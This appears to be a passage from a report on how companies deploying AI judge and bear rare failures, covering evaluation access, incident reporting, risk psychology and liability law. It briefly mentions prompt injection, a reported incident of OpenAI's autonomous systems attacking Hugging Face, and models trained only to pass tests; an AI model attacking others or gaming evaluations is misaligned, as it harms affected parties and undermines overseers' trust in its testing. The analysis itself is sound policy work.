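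Deployers could also organise the test themselves. If fifty of them paid $10,000 each, they would recover the cost within a year. But the other 950 would benefit without paying, so every deployer has a reason to wait for others to pay. Whether the provider has enough reason to pay depends on how much of the benefit it can collect from its customers.

A shared test of a model can't replace all local testing, because it doesn't cover the software that each deployer connects to the model or the permissions that each deployer grants it. It would be sensible to test the model once upstream and let each deployer test its own software and permissions.

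### Incident reports and certificates

Deployers can pool their experience of past failures only if somebody collects it. The public AI Incident Database relies heavily on news coverage, so it misses harms that never reach the press. It also doesn't count the uses that went well, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

Missing reports can reverse a deployer's decision about whether to buy a safeguard. If the 1,000 deployers caused three harms in three years but reported only one, the yearly chance of harm would appear to be 1 in 3,000, and the safeguard would wrongly look like a waste of money. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet, since a report may lead to lawsuits and bad publicity.

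Providers could report what they see across their customers. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, assessed 13 providers on four practices, including the reporting of incidents and policy violations (AIhub, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026). The nonprofit found uneven progress and warned that providers increasingly share information in private (*2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, 2026). A confidential report may help a regulator, but deployers learn nothing from it unless someone warns them.

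Incident reports can be useful even when they don't provide a reliable failure rate. If others can reproduce a failure, that shows the model is capable of it, however many tests the model has passed. If one deployer describes such a failure in enough detail, other deployers can check their own systems for it the same week. Those details may also help attackers, so the provider may need time to fix the flaw before anyone publishes them.

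With certification, an independent body would test a model against a standard, so deployers could look for a certificate instead of interpreting the evidence themselves. This could work well for frequent failures, but a certifier would need as much testing as anyone else to learn about very rare ones. Kaur calculates how much a clean test can show when a model is one of two candidates, one of which fails half as often as the other. If the worse one fails less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 prompts, even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't double the odds that the tested model is the safer one.

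Deciding what to certify is also a problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing audits before the science can support them. Companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could confirm or refute, and it is hard to tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on the tests. A certifier could more easily check a provider's procedures, such as whether it monitors its models and investigates incidents, which would be useful to a deployer but wouldn't provide a failure rate.

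### Evaluators inside the providers

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to give outside evaluators deeper access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the companies promised this access after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Deployers normally see only the finished model, so their own tests have the same limitation.

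In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for METR. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that six METR staff now work at the company and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

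Those redactions can be extensive. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to disclose this and describe what was missing, so readers know roughly where the gaps are but have to trust METR's judgement of the missing evidence. METR seems to use its independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

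OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that gives Transluce access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, may request redactions, and doesn't allow Transluce to publish results about models used only inside the company. The last restriction matters less to deployers, who use released models.

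Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people worked at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The terms also bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. One critic complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

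The providers also choose who evaluates them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI. Providers can also refuse outside testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

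The topics these assessments cover limit their usefulness to deployers more than the redactions do. OpenAI's first assessments focus on how models behave during training and inside the company, and METR's work at Anthropic has focused on AI that speeds up AI research. A bank that reads both won't learn how often its AI support agent will let a thief into an account. It may learn whether it can trust the provider's own tests and monitoring, which would be useful to the many British financial firms that rely mainly on their suppliers' assurances.

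## How people and managers judge rare losses

Even if a provider could tell a deployer exactly how often its model fails, someone at the deployer would still have to decide how much a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure matters. People judge such chances badly, in ways that psychologists can partly predict. They tend to give a small chance too much weight when they read about it and too little when they learn about it from experience. They also take a danger most seriously just after it has caused harm, whether or not the risk has increased.

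Most of the experiments behind these findings used students and small sums. Field studies have since found similar behaviour among homeowners and, more surprisingly, among managers of listed companies. Hardly anyone has studied this behaviour in companies that deploy AI, so applying the findings to them requires some inference.

### Reading about a risk and living with it

In 2003 Greg Barron and Ido Erev published an experiment in which people chose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One button always took away 3 points. The other took away 32 points a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, for a slightly worse average loss of 3.2. People pressed the second button 60% of the time, as Barron and Yechiam report in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (2009).

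People often gamble to avoid a certain loss, so this result alone doesn't show that they neglected the rare loss. But in another version, one button always cost 9 points, and the other cost 10 points nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise. Anyone who likes to gamble on losses should have preferred the second button, but people pressed it only 37% of the time. In both versions, they behaved as if the rare outcome were rarer than it was.

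A year later, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared this kind of learning with reading a description of the options. They gave 100 students a set of choices for small amounts of real money. Half the students read the amounts and the odds. The other half saw two buttons, could try each as often as they liked at no cost, and then made one choice that counted. The table gives the share who chose the option with the rare outcome.

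| Option with the rare outcome | Alternative | Rare outcome | Chosen after reading | Chosen after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | Win nothing (bad) | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for sure | Lose 32 (bad) | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for sure | Lose nothing (good) | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | Win 32 (good) | 48% | 20% |
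| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Win 4 (good) | 64% | 44% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Win 32 (good) | 64% | 12% |

Students who had sampled the buttons were less put off by a rare bad outcome, and less attracted by a rare good one, than students who had read the odds. Each figure comes from only 25 people, and the difference in the fifth row could be due to chance, but all six differences are in the same direction. The students who read the odds behaved roughly as *prospect theory* predicts. In this theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risks, people give small probabilities more weight than they should.

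Hertwig and colleagues think the same difference can lead doctors and parents to disagree about vaccines. A parent reads that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccination. The doctor knows the figure too, but has vaccinated many children and has probably never seen it happen.

### Whether small samples explain it

The typical student who sampled pressed the buttons only 15 times in total before choosing, and 78% of these students saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. In the choice with the possible loss of 32, all 12 students who had seen that loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

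Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that unrepresentative samples could fully explain the result. On their account, people who learn the odds from experience weigh probabilities just as people who read them do, so the students had made a reasonable choice with poor information.

Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, tested this by removing the sampling error. For each of 121 students, they first found two gambles the student liked about equally. Some students then read a description of the two gambles. Others drew all 100 balls from each of two boxes, with pen and paper to keep a tally, so they saw the exact odds. Of the students who drew balls, 38% chose the gamble with the rarer prize, compared with 56% of those who read the description. Small samples may have been enough to produce the earlier result, but the effect also occurs without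 them.

People can also overestimate the chance of a rare loss and still take the risk. In an experiment that both of Barron's later papers report, 24 students chose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20. Everyone saw the same sequence of outcomes, including the result of the option they hadn't chosen. In the second half, the students put the chance of the large loss at 27% on average. By that estimate, the gamble would lose an average of 5.4 points a turn, but they still chose it 80% of the time.

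A manager who calls an AI risk highly relevant in a survey may mean it, and may even overestimate the risk, while running the system as if the risk didn't exist.

Experience appears to lower the weight people give a rare event, but not always too far. Barron and Ursino cite one experiment in which the neglect of rare events disappeared when people watched the outcomes passively, and another in which people gave rare events less weight after experience than after a description, but not too little. In these experiments, "rare" means any chance up to 20%. If a harm has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, nearly every deployer's own sample contains no harm, and Fox and Hadar's explanation would be enough to account for the neglect.

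Their objection matters more for the remedy, because if small samples were the only problem, deployers who saw a pooled record of everyone's failures would judge the risk well. Barron and Ursino's students saw the complete record, and it didn't fully correct their choices.

### When a small chance counts as zero

People who read about a small risk may ignore it rather than overweight it. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that very unlikely events are "either ignored or over-weighted".

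Paul Slovic and colleagues found in a 1977 laboratory task that people bought insurance more readily against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Yet insurance is more useful against large losses, since most people can absorb a small one. Howard Kunreuther's surveys, summarised in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?* (Dessaint and Matray, 2017), found similar behaviour among homeowners in areas prone to floods or earthquakes, who usually thought a disaster too unlikely to insure against. After a disaster, uninsured homeowners were willing to pay ten times the normal price for insurance.

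In 1993 Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey had people bid for insurance against losses of varying probability. When the loss was very unlikely, the bids split into two groups, one at or near zero and the other far above the expected loss.

A split like this can make an average misleading. In the $20 million example, the $8,000 safeguard prevents $10,000 of expected harm a year. If half of all deployers would pay nothing for it and the other half would pay $20,000, their average valuation would be the correct $10,000, even though every deployer had misjudged its value and half would not buy it.

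Ignoring a small risk can also be sensible, up to a point. Kunreuther and Mark Pauly argued in 2004 that it takes time and effort to find out how likely a rare loss is and what protection costs. Someone who expects the answer to make little difference may reasonably not bother.

In the $20 million example, suppose the deployer would bear the whole loss and thinks its yearly chance of causing the harm is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Buying the safeguard would gain it $2,000 a year if the higher figure is right and lose it $7,000 a year if the lower one is. Without knowing which is right, it would lose an average of $2,500 a year by buying, so it doesn't buy. If it could find out, it would buy only if the higher figure was right, and would gain an average of $1,000 a year. An investigation that costs more than $1,000 for each year of use therefore isn't worth it.

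A deployer that gives the higher figure only a 5% chance of being right has even less reason to investigate, because the investigation is worth just $100 a year. Kunreuther and Pauly's argument therefore justifies some neglect, but it depends on the deployer's first guess about the risk. The deployer may have based that guess on a few years without a loss, which were very likely even if the higher figure is right.

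### Attention follows events

Floods are a good way to study how people react to rare losses, because Americans can look up which areas are likely to flood on official maps. Homeowners decide every year whether to buy flood insurance. The government sets the price, which doesn't go up after a flood.

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, matched records of flood insurance policies to large regional floods between 1990 and 2007. In flooded communities, the number of policies per person was 8% higher in the year of the flood, and 9% higher the year after, than in the year before the flood. It then declined steadily, and after nine years the effect had disappeared. The same rise and decline followed when another flood came.

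Most communities had decades of flood records, so residents could learn little from one more flood. A flood in one year also didn't make another more likely in the next. Gallagher worked out how homeowners would react if they remembered every flood since 1958, but the actual changes in insurance take-up were larger and briefer than that. They fitted much better if homeowners gave old floods less and less weight. With a full memory, the effect of a flood would have lasted about 15 years longer, according to the American Economic Association's *Will there be a spike in flood insurance take-up in 2016?* (2016).

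Television seems to have mattered as well. Communities that stayed dry but shared a local television market with a flooded one also bought more insurance, with an increase about a third as large as in the flooded community. The increase did not depend on how far they were from the flood or on whether the two places had similar flood histories, even though a similar history should have been a sign that the news was relevant to them. More expensive floods did not have a larger effect.

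"Forgetting" may not be quite the right word, because some people who remembered the flood had moved away. Insurance fell back faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers. But the rise after a flood was no larger in counties where many people move in, although it should have been if newcomers' ignorance explained everything. Companies also have newcomers, and the people who dealt with the last incident may no longer work there.

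It is also unclear whether people buy too little insurance before a flood or too much after one. Gallagher thinks people who discount old floods probably buy too little in normal years. If so, a flood temporarily corrects the shortfall. But most homeowners pay premiums 30% to 40% higher than their expected damage, and some who react to distant floods may be buying insurance they don't need.

People can also learn lasting lessons from an event. *Learning from experience* (Petkov and Ortega, 2025) compares homes inside the official flood zone with homes just outside it after one large flood. Insurance rose sharply in both areas. The increase vanished within three years inside the zone but mostly lasted outside it. Petkov and Ortega conclude that people outside the zone, many of whom had never been flooded, first learned from the flood that they were at risk. People inside already knew and were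 only reminded of it, and the effect of a reminder fades more easily.

In the laboratory, too, a rare loss makes people more careful for a while. In the experiment with the 15% chance of losing 20, students chose the gamble 77% of the time after a round without the loss and 56% just after a loss. Yet they also said that another loss was less likely just after one had happened. The timing varies between experiments. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes earlier studies of people in which caution dropped for about three rounds after a rare event, then rose to a peak 12 to 15 rounds after it.

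### Near misses that look like success

Sometimes a failure does no harm. For example, a support agent might give a caller access to someone else's account, and the caller might report it. The deployer then learns that the flaw exists and that it did no harm this time.

When luck prevents a loss, people seem to pay more attention to the good outcome than to the risk. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, participants judged the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. Participants who knew about earlier near misses also made riskier decisions than those who didn't.

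The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a whole organisation can make this mistake. She studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. In what she called *normalization of deviance*, an organisation breaks one of its own safety standards without harm and over time comes to treat the breach as normal.

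Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) retell the Challenger case in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. Engineers had openly documented that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. But every shuttle came back, and NASA took each safe return as further evidence that the erosion was acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the seals might fail in the cold. By then, managers no longer had to prove that a flight was safe, and anyone who wanted to delay it had to prove that it was unsafe. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely, but by the rule of three, that record could rule out only a failure rate above about 1 in 8.

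In Vaughan's account, the managers believed the launch was safe and did not knowingly risk lives to meet a launch date. Her explanation differs from one in which a company calculates that a precaution costs more than it saves. Fines and lawsuits can change that calculation, but they have less effect on people who don't think they are taking a risk.

Barkett and colleagues think the companies that develop AI are drifting in the same way. They point to commercial pressure, the habit of treating a release without incident as proof of safety, warnings that don't reach the people in charge, and outside overseers who have become too friendly. A review they cite covered 33 studies of industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear power, and found signs of normalization in every one.

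Barkett and colleagues make a suggestive case, but it has a serious weakness because investigators reconstruct these histories after a disaster. Organisations also relax rules that really were too strict, and those cases are rarely written up. From the inside, learning that a rule is unnecessary can look the same as getting used to breaking it. Barkett and colleagues grant that the changes they see at AI companies are consistent with either.

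### People who supervise AI agents

The security researcher Johann Rehberger, whom Willison (2025) quotes, applies Vaughan's idea to companies that use AI. He worries about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. He argues that companies let AI output trigger consequential actions with less and less human oversight because "it worked last time", and that they take the absence of a successful attack as a sign of good security.

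*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about the people who check an agent's work. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had written for public software projects. These people wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. They approved 30.1% of the agents' changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. They also left 22% fewer comments in the code in the latest tenth of their reviews than in the earliest tenth.

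Reviewers may have approved more of the agents' code because it had improved. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out, because they had no direct measure of its quality. They put weight on the fall in comments, but better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The stronger evidence against this explanation is that approval rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the date. Better code should have made newcomers more approving too. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The rise probably reflects a mixture of deserved trust and habit.

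Interviews and surveys are consistent with this. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful with an agent's permission requests and clicking through the familiar ones. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) had stopped checking closely until an AI system cited a nonexistent article, which the participant said "snapped me out of it". In an experiment described in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people who saw more errors used the AI tool less.

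New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, although The Decoder describes this difference as small. Users who stop approving every step and intervene when something looks wrong may be supervising more sensibly than before. This approach works for visible errors but does little against a rare failure that looks like ordinary work.

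### Whether companies correct the error

One might expect companies to judge rare losses much better than individuals do, because they can hire specialists, write procedures and put large decisions to a committee. Competitors should also overtake a company that keeps making expensive mistakes.

Dessaint and Matray tested this using 15 major hurricanes and nearly 12,000 American companies between 1987 and 2011. They focused on companies headquartered near the damage but outside it. A nearby hurricane didn't make another one more likely, but over the following months these companies built up about $15 million more in cash, on average, than companies further away. They also became more likely to mention hurricanes as a risk in their official filings. Both effects had disappeared two years later.

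The researchers compare the $15 million with the expected loss. A hurricane strike reduced a company's market value by about $14 million, and the chance of a strike was between 6% and 9%, so the expected loss was around $1 million. This comparison makes the managers look worse than they were, because a company that sets cash aside still has it, and a reserve of $1 million would be little use against a $14 million loss. By the researchers' figures, holding an average of $11 million in extra cash over the year costs roughly $400,000 in lost interest.

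The timing is much stronger evidence of a mistake. If holding extra cash made sense after the hurricane, it also made sense before the hurricane and two years later. A company that had learned something about hurricanes would have kept most of the money. Investors also valued each extra dollar at these companies 29 cents lower than at companies further away.

Some results do support the view that organisations correct their managers. Large companies reacted less, partly because they made more decisions in committees, although they could also borrow more easily and depended less on the local economy. By the third nearby hurricane, the reaction had disappeared. The managers may have learned to judge the risk correctly, or they may have got used to hurricanes and gone back to neglecting them. Dessaint and Matray can't tell which.

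A risk officer can help by remembering a danger that everyone else has forgotten. Banks give this job to separate teams, which may be one reason they hold their AI agents back. But the officer needs some independence from the people who want to launch. NASA's safety engineers reported to the managers who were under pressure to fly.

Competition corrects overreaction better than neglect. A company that buys unnecessary safeguards pays for them every year, so its rivals can undercut it. A company that skips the $8,000 safeguard in the $20 million example saves $80,000 over ten years and will almost certainly avoid the loss, so during that time it will usually look like the better-run business.

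The manager who makes the decision has an even shorter time horizon. A manager who skips the safeguard and stays in the job for five years saves the company $40,000 and has a 99.5% chance of leaving before anything goes wrong. Even a manager who judges the odds correctly could prefer to leave the problem to a successor.

### What this implies for deployers

Companies that deploy AI read about many risks in system cards, news stories and consultants' reports, but they experience few of them while running a system that works well nearly every day. The laboratory studies suggest, but don't prove, that this daily experience ends up affecting their judgment more than what they read. Barron and Ursino mention several experiments in which people knew the exact odds from the start and chose repeatedly. These people also underweighted the rare event.

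If this carries over, a deployer should be most cautious around launch, when it can rely only on descriptions. The tight limits that British financial firms place on their agents would fit this pattern, since few of them have much experience letting agents act alone. Caution should then fade as the system runs without trouble, even if nobody has tested it further. No study seems to have followed deployers long enough to show whether this happens.

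Deployers can have good reason to loosen an agent's limits. If an agent has answered 300,000 routine questions without an error, its deployer can reasonably stop checking its answers to them. But that record doesn't justify removing the second check that stops thieves from taking over accounts, because hardly any of those customers were trying to take over an account. The behavioural studies predict that deployers will often fail to make this distinction.

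After a widely reported AI failure, companies would probably test more and tighten controls, even if their own systems don't share the flaw. Some may overreact and withdraw a useful system. If the pattern seen after hurricanes holds here, most of the extra caution would be gone in about two years. It should last longer at companies that hadn't realised they were exposed, perhaps because they didn't know a supplier had built the same model into its software.

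## Who pays when a deployed AI system does harm

A deployer that knew its exact chance of failure and judged it without bias might still turn down a worthwhile safeguard, because it would compare the safeguard's cost only with the losses it expects to pay. Other people usually bear part of the harm.

### Following one loss

Suppose, as in the running example, that thieves trick the AI support agent into letting them into 20,000 customer accounts and take $1,000 from each, for a total of $20 million. At first the customers bear the whole loss. Some never notice it, others can't show how the thieves got in, and many decide that $1,000 isn't worth a lawsuit. If customers who lost $12 million in total don't pursue claims, the deployer owes the others $8 million, or 40% of the harm.

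The deployer can ask its provider to share the cost, but standard contracts limit the provider's share, often to one year's fees. Under that limit, a deployer that pays $100,000 a year for the model still has to cover the remaining $7.9 million. An insurer may pay some of that if the deployer has a policy that applies. A deployer with no insurance and only $5 million in assets goes bankrupt. The customers who won their claims then receive only part of what they are owed, unless the government makes up the difference.

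| Who bears the $20 million, without insurance | Deployer with ample assets | Deployer with $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who make no claim | $12 million | $12 million |
| Customers with unpaid claims | $0 | $2.9 million |
| Deployer | $7.9 million | $5 million |
| Provider | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |

Ignoring the provider's small payment, the deployer with ample assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $8 million. The $8,000 safeguard halves that chance, which saves this deployer an average of $4,000 a year and the deployer with $5 million an average of $2,500. If they care only about their own money, both are right to turn down the safeguard, even though it would prevent $10,000 of expected harm.

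### Harm that nobody sues over

Harm to third parties is what economists call an *externality*, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. The customers in the example can move to another company, and they might have insisted on better security if they had known about the risk. But the thieves might also use the stolen accounts to trick the customers' friends into sending money. Those friends never chose the deployer and can't take their business elsewhere. Unless the law makes the deployer pay them, the deployer has little financial reason to consider them.

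Lawsuits work best when one person suffers a large loss, knows about it and can show who caused it. When a harm is spread over many people, each person often loses little, doesn't know about it and can't show who caused it. A class action, in which many people sue together, can make small claims worth pursuing, but the members have to show that they suffered in a similar way. That is hard when a system treats each person differently and keeps no record they can see.

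Some harms give nobody the right to sue. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil gives the example of AI systems that interfere in elections or spread misinformation, but doubts that these risks are very large. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues more generally that companies building AI don't bear the cost of harms spread across society and so have limited reason to install safeguards.

*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, points out that companies may take less care if they expect to escape lawsuits or to be unable to pay damages, because in both cases they would avoid part of the cost of the harm they cause.

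### Companies that can't pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident and owe $100,000. This person can't lose more than $30,000, so the other $70,000 doesn't affect how careful they are. A company whose assets are worth less than the harm it could cause is in the same position.

The size of the problem depends on the legal rule. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell showed that a company with few enough assets will then take no care, and that care increases with assets. Under *negligence*, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Taking that care removes its liability completely, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely, so even a fairly poor company may find it worthwhile.

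The savings of $4,000 and $2,500 assume strict liability. If courts instead applied negligence and treated the safeguard as part of proper care, the deployer with $5 million would save its whole expected payment of $5,000 a year by buying the safeguard. That is still less than the safeguard's $8,000 cost. The deployer would need at least $8 million at stake to justify the purchase, compared with $16 million under strict liability. The wealthier deployer, which expects to pay $8 million, would just break even.

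But a court can require the safeguard only if someone shows it was available and worth its cost. Deployers often can't tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 2,000 chance, so a judge may struggle to as well.

Companies with few assets also have less reason to buy insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses they would never have borne. In Shavell's example, that part is seven-tenths of the premium for full cover. For the deployer with $5 million, which would owe its customers $8 million, it is three-eighths.

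Providers, too, may be unable to pay if the harm is large enough. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, doubts that any AI company could pay for a catastrophe on that scale or larger. Friedman proposes that the other leading developers pay whatever the responsible company can't, with riskier companies paying more. Developers would then have a reason to watch each other, but they might also take less care because others would help to pay. Friedman therefore suggests that the responsible company should normally use up its own money first.

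Weil proposes instead that courts award extra damages for near misses, which are harms that a company can pay for but that could easily have been catastrophes. This depends on near misses being common. If there were 1,000 for every catastrophe, the extra damages could account for a harm 1,000 times larger than a company could pay for or insure. If there were only ten, the extra damages would probably be too small to change what developers do.

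### When Texas drillers had to insure

A change in Texas law let the economist Judson Boomhower test whether companies behave as Shavell predicted. Oil and gas drillers can pollute water, lose control of a well or abandon it without sealing it. Four-fifths of the drillers in Texas had yearly revenue below about $1 million, so they could cause more damage than they could pay for and use bankruptcy to avoid paying the rest.

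In June 2001 the state passed a law requiring drillers to buy cover for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers based their prices on a driller's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). The law took effect for each company when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Because the regulator had assigned the renewal months and companies couldn't change them, Boomhower could compare the output of companies that already needed cover with that of companies that did not yet need it. For other outcomes, Boomhower compared results before and after the change and used neighbouring Louisiana as a check.

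Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* gives these estimates:

| Outcome | Change after the requirement |
|---|---|
| Companies leaving the industry in the first year | Up 5 to 6 percentage points, to about 16% |
| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80% of companies | Down 5% |
| Abandoned wells per lease among companies that left | Down 65% |
| Violations of water protection rules per lease | Down 25% |
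| Well blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% relative to Louisiana |

About 28% of the smallest fifth of companies left that year, compared with 7% of the largest fifth. Violations by large drillers hardly changed. If better technology or stricter inspections had caused the improvement, large drillers should probably have improved too.

The result for blowouts is less certain than the others, because Boomhower had only statewide totals and couldn't match each blowout to a company. Boomhower also checked the other drilling rules that Texas changed in 2001 and 2002, and most were procedural and unlikely to explain the results.

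Part of the improvement came from the worst small drillers leaving rather than becoming more careful. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that most of the production they gave up went to larger companies with better environmental records. This matters for judging the law because Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that asset and insurance requirements can shut out companies that ought to operate. In Texas, some of the lost production was so expensive that it may have done more harm than good.

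The requirement did not permanently solve the problem. By April 2026 Texas had more than 12,000 abandoned wells without a solvent owner, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas’s orphaned well count continues to grow*. Older wells had passed to smaller and smaller companies, some of which went out of business, and taxpayers had to pay to seal the wells. A lawyer quoted in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland’s Water Reserve* (2026) said that a bankrupt company with no money left cannot pay for clean-up.

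Like a small driller, a start-up that runs an AI agent for thousands of customers has few assets but can do a lot of damage. Insurers could look up a driller's safety record, but a new AI service hardly has one. Shavell found that compulsory insurance can make companies less careful when insurers can't observe how careful they are, so a similar requirement could be less effective for AI start-ups.

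### What the provider's contract covers

A deployer that can pay its victims may hope to recover some of the money from the provider, but the standard contracts allow little of this. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary from a website that tracks companies' terms, a business can recover from OpenAI at most what it paid in the previous twelve months, and disputes go to arbitration instead of court. The summary also quotes a clause under which OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services, which are used "at your own risk". The agreement dates from December 2025, and a change in May 2026 affected only its heading (ConductAtlas, 2026).

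Anthropic's terms also cap liability at twelve months' fees and rule out claims for lost profits and lost data, according to ConductAtlas. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms.

Copyright is the main exception. Both companies offer their business customers an *indemnity*, a promise to cover somebody else's legal costs and damages, for certain intellectual property claims. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend it to claims that a model's output infringes somebody's rights, but the customer can lose this protection in some cases, depending on what it knew or should have known. Anthropic's cap doesn't apply to its indemnities. When Anthropic began to cover output, it excluded some claims arising from the customer's own prompts or from forbidden uses, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

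By late 2023, Microsoft, Google, Adobe and several others were already offering similar protection against copyright claims, although the main lawsuits were still undecided. Providers will evidently take on a risk before a court makes them pay for it, at least when customers know about the risk and can compare what each provider offers. These promises don't cover the harm when an agent lets thieves into accounts.

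An indemnity can also require the deployer to protect the AI developer. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's customers cover third-party claims that concern their own data or their violations of Anthropic's policies. If a victim sues Anthropic over either, the deployer may have to pay.

A *warranty*, a contractual promise about quality, could move more of the risk to the provider. But software companies often promise only that a product will match its documentation, and a model's documentation doesn't give the failure rate in a particular deployer's service. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* found three contracts in which companies that build on Anthropic's models have their own customers acknowledge that they shouldn't rely on factual claims in the output without checking them independently.

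These contracts give the deployer more reason to test than the provider has, even though the provider can often test more cheaply. In the earlier example, 1,000 deployers used one model, and a $500,000 test would find a flaw whose fix would halve each deployer's chance of harm. If each deployer pays the provider $100,000 a year and could recover at most that much, the fix lowers the provider's expected contract payouts by only $50 a year per deployer, or $50,000 in total. The provider would need ten years to recover the cost of the test, although the fix would prevent $10 million of harm every year. The provider may test anyway to protect its reputation and future sales, or because it worries that victims will sue it directly.

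### How courts divide responsibility

A liability cap normally binds only the companies that agreed to it, so it doesn't limit claims from a deployer's users, who rarely have a contract with the provider.

The tribunal in the Air Canada case rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The case was easy to prove because Jake Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation and could calculate the loss to the cent.

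Suing a supplier of AI software is harder, as *Mobley v. Workday* shows. Workday provides hiring software, and the employers who use it are the deployers. Derek Mobley alleges that the software unlawfully rejected his applications for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal court in California held that Workday could be liable under antidiscrimination law as an "agent" of the employers, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). The court found it plausible that employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

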